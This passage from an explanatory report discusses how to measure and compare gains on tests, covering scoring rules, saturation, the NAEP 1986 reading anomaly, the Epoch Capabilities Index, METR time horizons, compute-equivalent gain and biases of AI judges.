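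The linear score and the log-ratio score both give 0 for matching the baseline and 1 for matching the reference. If the baseline is 100 and the reference is 1,000, a result of 10,000 gets a linear score of 11 and a log-ratio score of 2. On one problem in ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest tasks, results span four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

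The logarithm follows from requiring that improving a result by a factor x and then by a factor y earn the sum of the credits for each improvement. The credit f must then satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous solutions are multiples of log x. Someone who cares about the profit in dollars may reject this requirement, since doubling $10 isn't worth as much as doubling $10,000.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty items

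A test can measure a gain only if it has items of the right difficulty. If every item is far too hard for both versions of a system, both score near the bottom and a real improvement may not show. This is called a floor effect. The same problem occurs when the items are so easy that both versions get almost everything right, which is called a ceiling effect.

A test can also miss a gain if there is a gap in the middle of its range of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) considers a system that improves only on tasks within a certain range of difficulty. If the test has no items in that range, its possible results have the same probabilities as if nothing had changed, so repeating the test any number of times won't reveal the gain.

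The floor of a multiple-choice test is above zero, because a system that guesses among k options gets 1/k of the items right on average. If a system either knows an answer or guesses evenly, and c = 1/k, then

share of items known = (p − c) / (1 − c)

On a test with four options per question, correcting for guessing turns a rise from 60% to 67% into a rise from 46.7% to 56%. The gain grows from 7 points to 9.3, and the relative gain grows from 11.7% to 20%. Error reduction stays at 17.5%, because the correction multiplies the gain and the original error rate by the same factor.

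The assumption about guessing is often wrong. A system may rule out two options and guess between the others, which makes the correction too small. Wrong options can also attract people who hold a common misconception. Guessing would give 20% on the five-option tests in Hake's survey, but he notes that students with entirely mistaken ideas about motion may score lower.

Faulty items lower the highest score that correct answers can earn. If the official answers to 3 of 100 items are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 97%. A rise from 90% to 97%, normally counted as a 70% reduction in errors, then removes all the errors that better answers could remove. For a rise from 60% to 67%, allowing for the faulty items changes the error reduction only from 17.5% to 18.9%. Error reduction is therefore least trustworthy at high scores, where one extra mistake after the change would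 also lower the 70% figure to 60%. Faulty items are common enough that maintainers look for them. One version of AgentBench OS, a test of work on a computer's operating system, omits six of the original 125 tasks because they were ill-posed.

### Measuring capability after a test has saturated

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The usual remedy is a harder test, but writing and checking one takes time. The paper's researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, asked whether the way a model solves easy items indicates how well it would do on hard ones.

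They simulated saturation with past models and tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the models of the previous half-year as references. Items that the three strongest references all solved formed the "saturated" set, and the rest formed the hard set. They used item response theory to estimate each model's latent ability from the hard items alone. They then tried to predict this ability from transcripts (the full records of a model's work) of saturated items that the model had solved.

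The best method used a language model as a judge. It read two correct transcripts for the same item and chose the one that it thought came from the more capable model. Each pair appeared in both orders, in case the judge favoured whichever came first. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known, showed how strongly the judge's preferences tracked differences in ability. If θᵣ is a reference model's ability, ℓ is the log-odds that the judge prefers the new model to it, and s is the judge's sensitivity, then

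estimated ability of the new model = θᵣ + ℓ / s

If a judge with a sensitivity of 1 prefers the new model 73% of the time, the new model is estimated to be about one unit above the reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over reference models and benchmarks, pulled somewhat towards the references' mean ability.

In one example, two models correctly answered the same question about quantum mechanics. The weaker model mostly recalled a standard result, while the stronger one derived it. When the judge compared the two transcripts, it preferred the stronger model's, whichever transcript came first. When it rated each transcript separately from 1 to 10, both received a 6.

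Across 16 new models, using paired transcripts cut the average squared error 5.3-fold, from 1.37 with the baseline to 0.26. Because every observed answer was correct, the baseline had no scores to use and gave each new model the average ability of the older ones. This assumed no progress, so a forecast that allowed for progress would probably have been harder to beat. A more cautious statistical analysis of the same errors put the ratio to the baseline at 0.42 (plausible range 0.20 to 0.93), a reduction of about 2.4-fold. The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in science or mathematics.

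The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. When the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) entered the comparison in early 2025, judges underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning only about halved the squared error. Judging more items didn't always help, since a judge with a consistent bias repeats it on every item.

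The method is still coarse for measuring a gain between successive versions. In coding, where it worked best, its average squared error was 0.14, so its estimates were typically off by about 0.37 units. By the researchers' own estimates, Kimi K2.6 is only 0.21 units above its predecessor, K2.5. Comparing the two versions' transcripts directly might work better, but the researchers didn't test comparisons between new models.

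Changing a test's scoring can also delay saturation. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* recommends graded credit that continues above the reference result. A log-ratio score capped at 3 could rank both groups of systems in the study, while the linear score left the earlier group's top ten tied.

### All-or-nothing and partial credit

The scoring rule can change the size of a gain even when the answers are identical. Suppose a system's accuracy on each step of a task rises from 90% to 95%, and its errors on different steps are independent. If each correct step earns partial credit, the gain is 5 points. If the system gets credit only when all L steps are right, its score is its per-step accuracy raised to the power L.

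| Steps needed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 77.4% | 18.3 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25.0 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 |

All four rows describe the same improvement. The gain in points grows with the length of the task at first, then shrinks as both scores approach the floor.

This arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about early large language models. In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many of the sudden jumps came from the scoring. In their simple model, the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

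p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α < 0

An exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is then roughly p(N)^L, which stays near zero for small models and climbs steeply for larger ones. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L × (1 − p(N)), which falls smoothly as N grows.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size. Scoring the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them showed gradual improvement instead. With more test items, even the small models scored above chance, which the original tests had too few items to detect.

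Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way, by applying a threshold. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.260 to 0.240. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For another model family, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice marks with Brier scores. They also created a jump in small image-processing networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

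One reply is that people often need all-or-nothing success. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute also depends on what a metric indicates about mastery of the task. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it can detect progress before the first complete success. But an evaluator who reports only partial credit could miss the point at which a system becomes useful or dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

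Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared checkpoints' scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. The last two metrics are continuous, so a pass threshold can't be the cause.

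*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total range of results by a typical step between model sizes. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score 8.5, below the threshold for a jump, even though the last step is from 20% to 90%.

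*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence that something in a model can reorganise suddenly, but a sudden change in word statistics is not necessarily a sudden gain in any ability users want.

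## Comparing gains when the test changes

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 in reading and other subjects. It tests different pupils each time, so a gain or loss describes an age group rather than any one child. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that NAEP's staff compared the reading results of 1984 and 1986 and found a substantial fall among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight rise among 13-year-olds.

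Archie Lapointe, the assessment's executive director, called the fall "unbelievable" because the 13-year-olds' scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and because neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). His staff considered several possible causes, including faulty sampling, faulty statistics, the types of question, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out NAEP's changes to the test, and they had no data to estimate the effect of those changes.

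NAEP had planned several changes at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the eligible ages, a single spring testing period instead of three spread over the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. A panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and asked pupils more questions about their background. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of the panel thought such changes had probably caused the fall. The gap between high and low scorers had widened, so the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 results were unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have led more pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed.

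Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard University's reading laboratory, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and came from changes in what schools taught and how. She thought, for example, that schools' move away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words, might have harmed the weakest 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so much.

Nobody could settle the dispute with the 1984 and 1986 results, because both the pupils and the test had changed. NAEP therefore gave both tests to pupils in 1988, a design that statisticians call a bridge. If comparable groups of pupils take the two tests in the same year, any difference between their averages beyond chance comes from the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that pupils average 60 on the old test in one year and 50 on the new test two years later. In the bridge year, one group averages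 61 on the old test and a similar group averages 53 on the new one. The new test is therefore 8 points harder, so 8 of the 10 lost points came from the test and 2 from the pupils. This assumes that the new test was just as hard when pupils first took it.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the real bridge in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* and attributed most of the apparent decline to the test. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they found that average reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large declines in the original results probably arose because pupils saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, says more cautiously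 that the drop resulted "in part" from changes in the order and context of the questions. Zwick and colleagues' 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend reports. The official averages for 1984 and 1988 are nearly equal. *Student proficiency in reading, by percentile and age*, a table from the US government's education statistics centre (NCES), lists averages of 288.8 and 290.1 for 17-year-olds and 210.9 and 211.8 for 9-year-olds, on a scale where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of about 40. Chall seems to have been right that reading had declined a little, but a change in teaching is unlikely to have caused a decline that disappeared within two years.

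After this episode, NAEP split its assessment into a main version, which can change with the curriculum, and a trend version, which keeps the same booklets and procedures, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. But even an unchanged item can come to measure something different. Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because the news had covered acid rain so heavily and not because pupils had learned more science. In 2006, Florida's state test moved the items it shared with earlier years to new positions. Those items turned out easier than expected, and reviewers thought the move was by far the most likely explanation.

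NAEP applied this lesson in 2004, when it modernised the trend version and ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the results differed by only a few points, so NAEP kept the existing scale. The old-style booklets retained science and writing questions in their first two blocks only to preserve the context of the other questions.

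### Revised AI tests

Language models usually answer each item in a separate conversation, so item order matters less for them than for pupils. But the people who run AI tests often revise the items, the marking or the analysis, and three tests changed in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4.

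Subtracting 5% from 97.6% compares scores on two different tests, and the old marking may have rejected some correct answers. But correcting the test can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors, and the early model had actually answered all of those correctly, it would have solved only about half of the problems.

METR, a research organisation, estimates AI systems' "time horizons", or how long a task they can complete. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to its analysis that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, and the later figure is 293. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, has a time horizon of 719 minutes. Subtracting the January figure from 719 would give a gain of 399 minutes instead of 426.

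ARC Prize revised the first results for ARC-AGI-3, its collection of puzzle games, within about a month. The March 2026 version of its paper gave the best score by a frontier model as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April version gave 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. Using the April figure instead of the March one barely changes the gain in percentage points, from 7.4 to 7.3, but it lowers the ratio between the scores from 21 to 16.

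### Running the old system on the new test

A bridge between two versions of a test is easier to build for AI systems than for pupils. Pupils who were 17 in 1984 were older by 1988, but a stored model can take the revised test unchanged. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model scored 45% on the original test and a new model scores 70% on the revised one. If the old model scores 57% on the revised test, the gain is 13 points, and the other 12 points of the 25-point difference came from the revision.

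If the revision only removed items or corrected the official answers, the tester doesn't need to run the old model again. Rescoring its stored answers against the revised test gives the same comparison for almost no money and adds no new randomness.

Rerunning the old model is not always possible or informative. Providers withdraw old models, and a model that is still available may run with different default settings. The new test may also be so hard that the old model scores zero, so the rerun shows only that the model's ability is below the range the test can measure. An evaluator then has to compare the two models indirectly, using other models whose abilities lie between theirs.

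Education researchers compare scores on different tests through linking, which *Coming to Terms* defines as using established statistical methods to connect the scores and report them on a common scale. Links can become inaccurate over time. For example, a formula that predicts national results from a state's own test quite accurately one year may be inaccurate the next.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

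The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind developed together. It uses one formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from item response theory. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The formula treats a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a single item.

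An invented example with three models and two benchmarks shows how the linking works. Both slopes are 1.

1. Model X scores 27% on benchmark 1. Since σ(−1) is 27%, X is one unit below benchmark 1.
2. Model Y scores 50% on benchmark 1, so Y is level with it.
3. Y also scores 12% on benchmark 2. Since σ(−2) is 12%, benchmark 2 is two units above Y.
4. Model Z scores 50% on benchmark 2, so Z is level with it.

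Z is therefore three units above X, although X and Z never took the same test. The comparison depends on Y, so an error in either of Y's scores would change the estimated gap between X and Z.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so software searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones overall. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would connect the benchmarks better.

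The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and unit by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, gaining one unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, which would raise a score of 50% to 73%. Few people find this unit intuitive, so Ho and colleagues suggest measuring in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65 with high reasoning effort, so one jump is 1.05 units. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

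Epoch publishes the index on a scale with larger numbers, where GPT-4 scores 125.8 points and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists it at 167. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra is 17 points, or about 70% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch's tables differ slightly between editions, so both scores in a subtraction should come from the same edition.

The method has weaknesses besides its units. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most scores there come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The fit uses each benchmark's average score, not its individual items, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different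 models.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR has people do the tasks and records how long they need, has the model attempt the same tasks, and then fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

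Here t is the time people take to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR measures each task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

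| Time a person takes | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which is more relevant to someone who needs reliable results. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in a few minutes, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

Gains on this scale can be measured in minutes or in doublings. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes, or 1.3 doublings. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by roughly 6 percentage points with each doubling, so this gain is equivalent to about 8 points on an ordinary test score.

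Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models and kept the rest for checking. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. The fitted formula is

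horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

One unit of capability therefore corresponds to a 40-fold rise in the horizon. At the trend of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. On a graph, the same progress rises steadily when measured in index points but accelerates when measured in minutes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An older approach expresses a gain as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare tools, prompts and other additions that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. A 5-point rise on one benchmark may reflect a larger improvement than a 5-point rise on another, so they converted the rises into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. They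 define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the addition.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach p* without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that every model makes the best possible use of its training compute. A result of 5 means that the addition helped as much as five times the training compute would have, and a result of 1 means that it didn't help at all.

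Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from published papers. They often found only a lower bound on the gain, because a small model with an addition had beaten a large model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

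| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 | Facts, mathematics and dates |
| Toolformer | More than 7 | Question answering |
| Prompting to reason step by step | More than 9 | Many benchmarks |
| Agent software (LATS) | More than 10 | HumanEval |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | About 5 | Science and technology |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | More than 67 | Mathematics |
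| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 | Instruction following |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | None | Many language tests |

Training a model to use one of the additions typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some additions made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run, and a few raised the running cost even further.

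These figures are specific to a benchmark and a family of models. Toolformer's gain of more than 20 doesn't mean that its tools helped as much in general as 20 times the training compute would, since extra training tends to improve almost everything, while a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic. The figure for instruction following is enormous, apparently in part because ordinary pretraining teaches that skill so poorly.

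Ho and colleagues' work provides a more recent figure of the same kind, for improvements in training methods. They write capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because models in one family share a training method. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in methods was therefore worth exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times the compute.

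The central estimate is 4, 5 or 20 times a year, depending on the model family used for k, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The conversion is even less certain for large gains. The 1.05-unit jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would equal about a 190-fold increase in compute using k from LLaMA 2, and about a 6,300-fold increase using k from LLaMA 3.1.

### Equal numbers and unequal gains

A claim that progress has doubled in speed requires an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size. There are good reasons to doubt that any of these AI scales has equal units.

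The size of a unit on the Epoch index depends on the assumed curve. Suppose three versions of a model score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, the two steps are equal, at one unit each. But statisticians also use S-shaped curves that rise faster on one side than on the other. On one of these, the complementary log-log curve, the second step is three quarters as large as the first. On the mirror image of that curve, the second step is 14% larger than the first. Each curve can reproduce the three scores exactly, so we can't tell from the scores which one is right.

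Adding benchmarks helps only if they all follow a curve of the same shape, as Epoch's formula assumes. Without this assumption, the data may still show which model is more capable, but not by how much. Suppose real progress slows just as test makers produce benchmarks that separate models more finely. Scores could keep rising at the old rate, and the software could distinguish this case from steady progress only by relying on the assumption about the curve.

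The choice of curve matters little for broad comparisons. Models' index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the index. But the choice can affect finer claims, such as that one new release was a bigger step than another.

If we chose benchmarks that all have the same slope, each unit on the scale would represent the same improvement in answering benchmark questions, but ability in real mathematics or programming might not rise in proportion.

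New benchmarks can also change what the index measures. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If Epoch added several coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise in the index even if the models didn't change.

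This possibility complicates one of the index's best-known findings, Ho and colleagues' estimate that progress at the frontier sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models appeared later that year and are a plausible cause. But many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models excel. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the tests.

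METR's horizons show a similar acceleration in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because METR's collection also combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the others are longer projects that require many correct steps. As with all-or-nothing scoring, steady progress on each step could therefore appear to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. This explanation fits the timing and the slopes, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much of the acceleration would remain if the tests had stayed the same.

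Fitting one curve to the two kinds of task, which behave differently, can also make better results produce a lower score. If someone edits METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon *falls* by about 25%. The success rate then drops more sharply between short and long tasks, so the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter time.

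A minute of time horizon may not represent the same amount of capability at every point on the scale. If it did, the 426-minute gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all earlier work on AI, which had reached 293 minutes with Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone would describe a single new version that way. Measured by the 80% horizon, the gain is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it.

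Counting doublings removes the paradox. The rise from 1 minute to 293 is 8.2 doublings, and the rise from 293 to 719 is 1.3. Differences in skill also tend to multiply the time people take on a task, which gives some support for counting this way. METR's own engineers finished tasks from METR's code about 10 times faster than the people METR had hired to set the human times, though few would call the engineers 10 times as capable. The result also shows that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of person.

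Someone who pays for work by the hour may still prefer to measure gains in minutes, because a system that handles jobs twice as long might be worth about twice as much to them, whatever this implies about its intelligence. The data don't determine which scale to use, so a report should say which one it uses before it describes progress as steady or exponential.

Compute-equivalent gain has a similar problem. Compute has a true zero and equal units, but a tenfold increase may improve a model's performance a lot on one test and hardly at all on another that is nearly saturated. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 would then represent very different improvements on the two tests.

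### Epoch's and METR's own cautions

Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means and that one number can't fully describe a model. They say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would give informative results. Epoch accepts in its FAQ that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But it still treats the index as proportional to capability, or at least to how impressive a model is, and interprets a change in the trend as a real change in the speed of progress.

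Ho and colleagues also argue that many uses of the index, such as their estimate of how fast training methods improve, don't require interpreting a single score. This addresses the complaint that the units are obscure but not that they are unequal, because the estimate of 6 times a year assumes that k is the same at every level of capability. On a related point, they acknowledge that they lacked the data to test whether progress in methods depends on the scale of training.

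Ho and colleagues' simulations of acceleration have a similar limit. In artificial data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But they made the difficulty of new benchmarks rise steadily throughout, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the method performs when the benchmarks change in kind. In data with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

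METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity doesn't translate directly to other work. Its studies of software developers support this. While time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of how AI tools affect developers' speed went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR also says that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Measuring the next large gain will therefore require new, longer tasks, and older models will have to attempt them too if the horizons are to remain comparable.

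## More answers, better answers or new abilities

An AI system that improves may do more work at the same standard, do the same work to a higher standard, or solve problems it couldn't solve before. The size of the gain doesn't show which of these happened. Each kind of improvement needs a different measure, and one measure can rise while another falls.

### More work at the same quality

To measure a gain in quantity, an evaluator sets a fixed standard for the work and measures how much the system completes, or how much time or money each piece takes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes such a test. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as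 fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the faster code had to pass the same correctness checks. The newer model's program therefore does the same job as the older model's in about a seventeenth of the time. This measures how fast the program runs, not how fast the model wrote it. The published description doesn't include how much time or computing power each model had to rewrite the code, so part of the gain could come from the newer model having more of either.

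The number 52 also depends on how inefficient the starting program was. A program can become 50 times as fast if it spends 98% of its time on unnecessary work, which a well-tuned program doesn't do. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. It considers comparisons on the same task more informative, including one with a skilled human researcher. The researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

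Counting output without a fixed standard is much less informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and the company suspects even this is somewhat too high. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. If they are right, the average quality of the code fell for a while as the amount grew, and counting lines could not have detected this.

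### Better answers

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a person or another model has to judge an essay or a piece of advice. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for medical advice might give 4 points for naming the likely cause, 4 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. The gain is the difference in average points before and after the change. A rubric shows which criteria earned the points, but the score won't reflect an improvement in anything left off the list.

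The other common method is pairwise preference, in which the judge picks the better of the old and new answers without knowing which is which. The share of wins measures how often the new system's answer is better, but not by how much. A system that is slightly better on every question wins 100% of the comparisons, while one that is much better on 60% of the questions and slightly worse on the rest wins only 60%.

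Anthropic used pairwise judging to compare models' research judgment. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a human researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the human had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With only 129 moments, a 13-point difference is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

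A Claude judge might prefer suggestions from Claude models. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is good evidence against a blanket preference for Claude, but it doesn't rule out a preference for some feature of the newer model's writing.

Length is the best-known feature of that kind. Human and AI judges tend to favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If a new version of a system answers every question at greater length than the old one, but no better, it will win 60% of the comparisons. An evaluator can look for this bias by comparing only answers of similar length, or by padding some of the old answers with empty phrases and checking whether the padded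 copies beat the originals.

A change of judge also changes the scores. In this invented example, a new judge is more generous than the old one:

| | Old system's answers | New system's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | Not graded |
| New judge | 6.9 | 7.2 |

Subtracting 6.0 from 7.2 gives a gain of 1.2 points, but 0.9 of that comes from the change of judge. The evaluator has to rescore the old answers with the new judge to find the real gain of 0.3. This works like the bridge between two versions of a test. The old answers also need rescoring when the judge is a model that its developer updates without notice.

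Anthropic also has a Claude judge mark whole coding sessions as successes or failures. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. For a trend like this, the same version of the judge should mark every month's sessions. The tasks also vary because they come from engineers' daily work, and Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

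### When one gain hides another loss

Suppose a company changes its help-desk system so that it answers faster. All these figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 100 | 160 |
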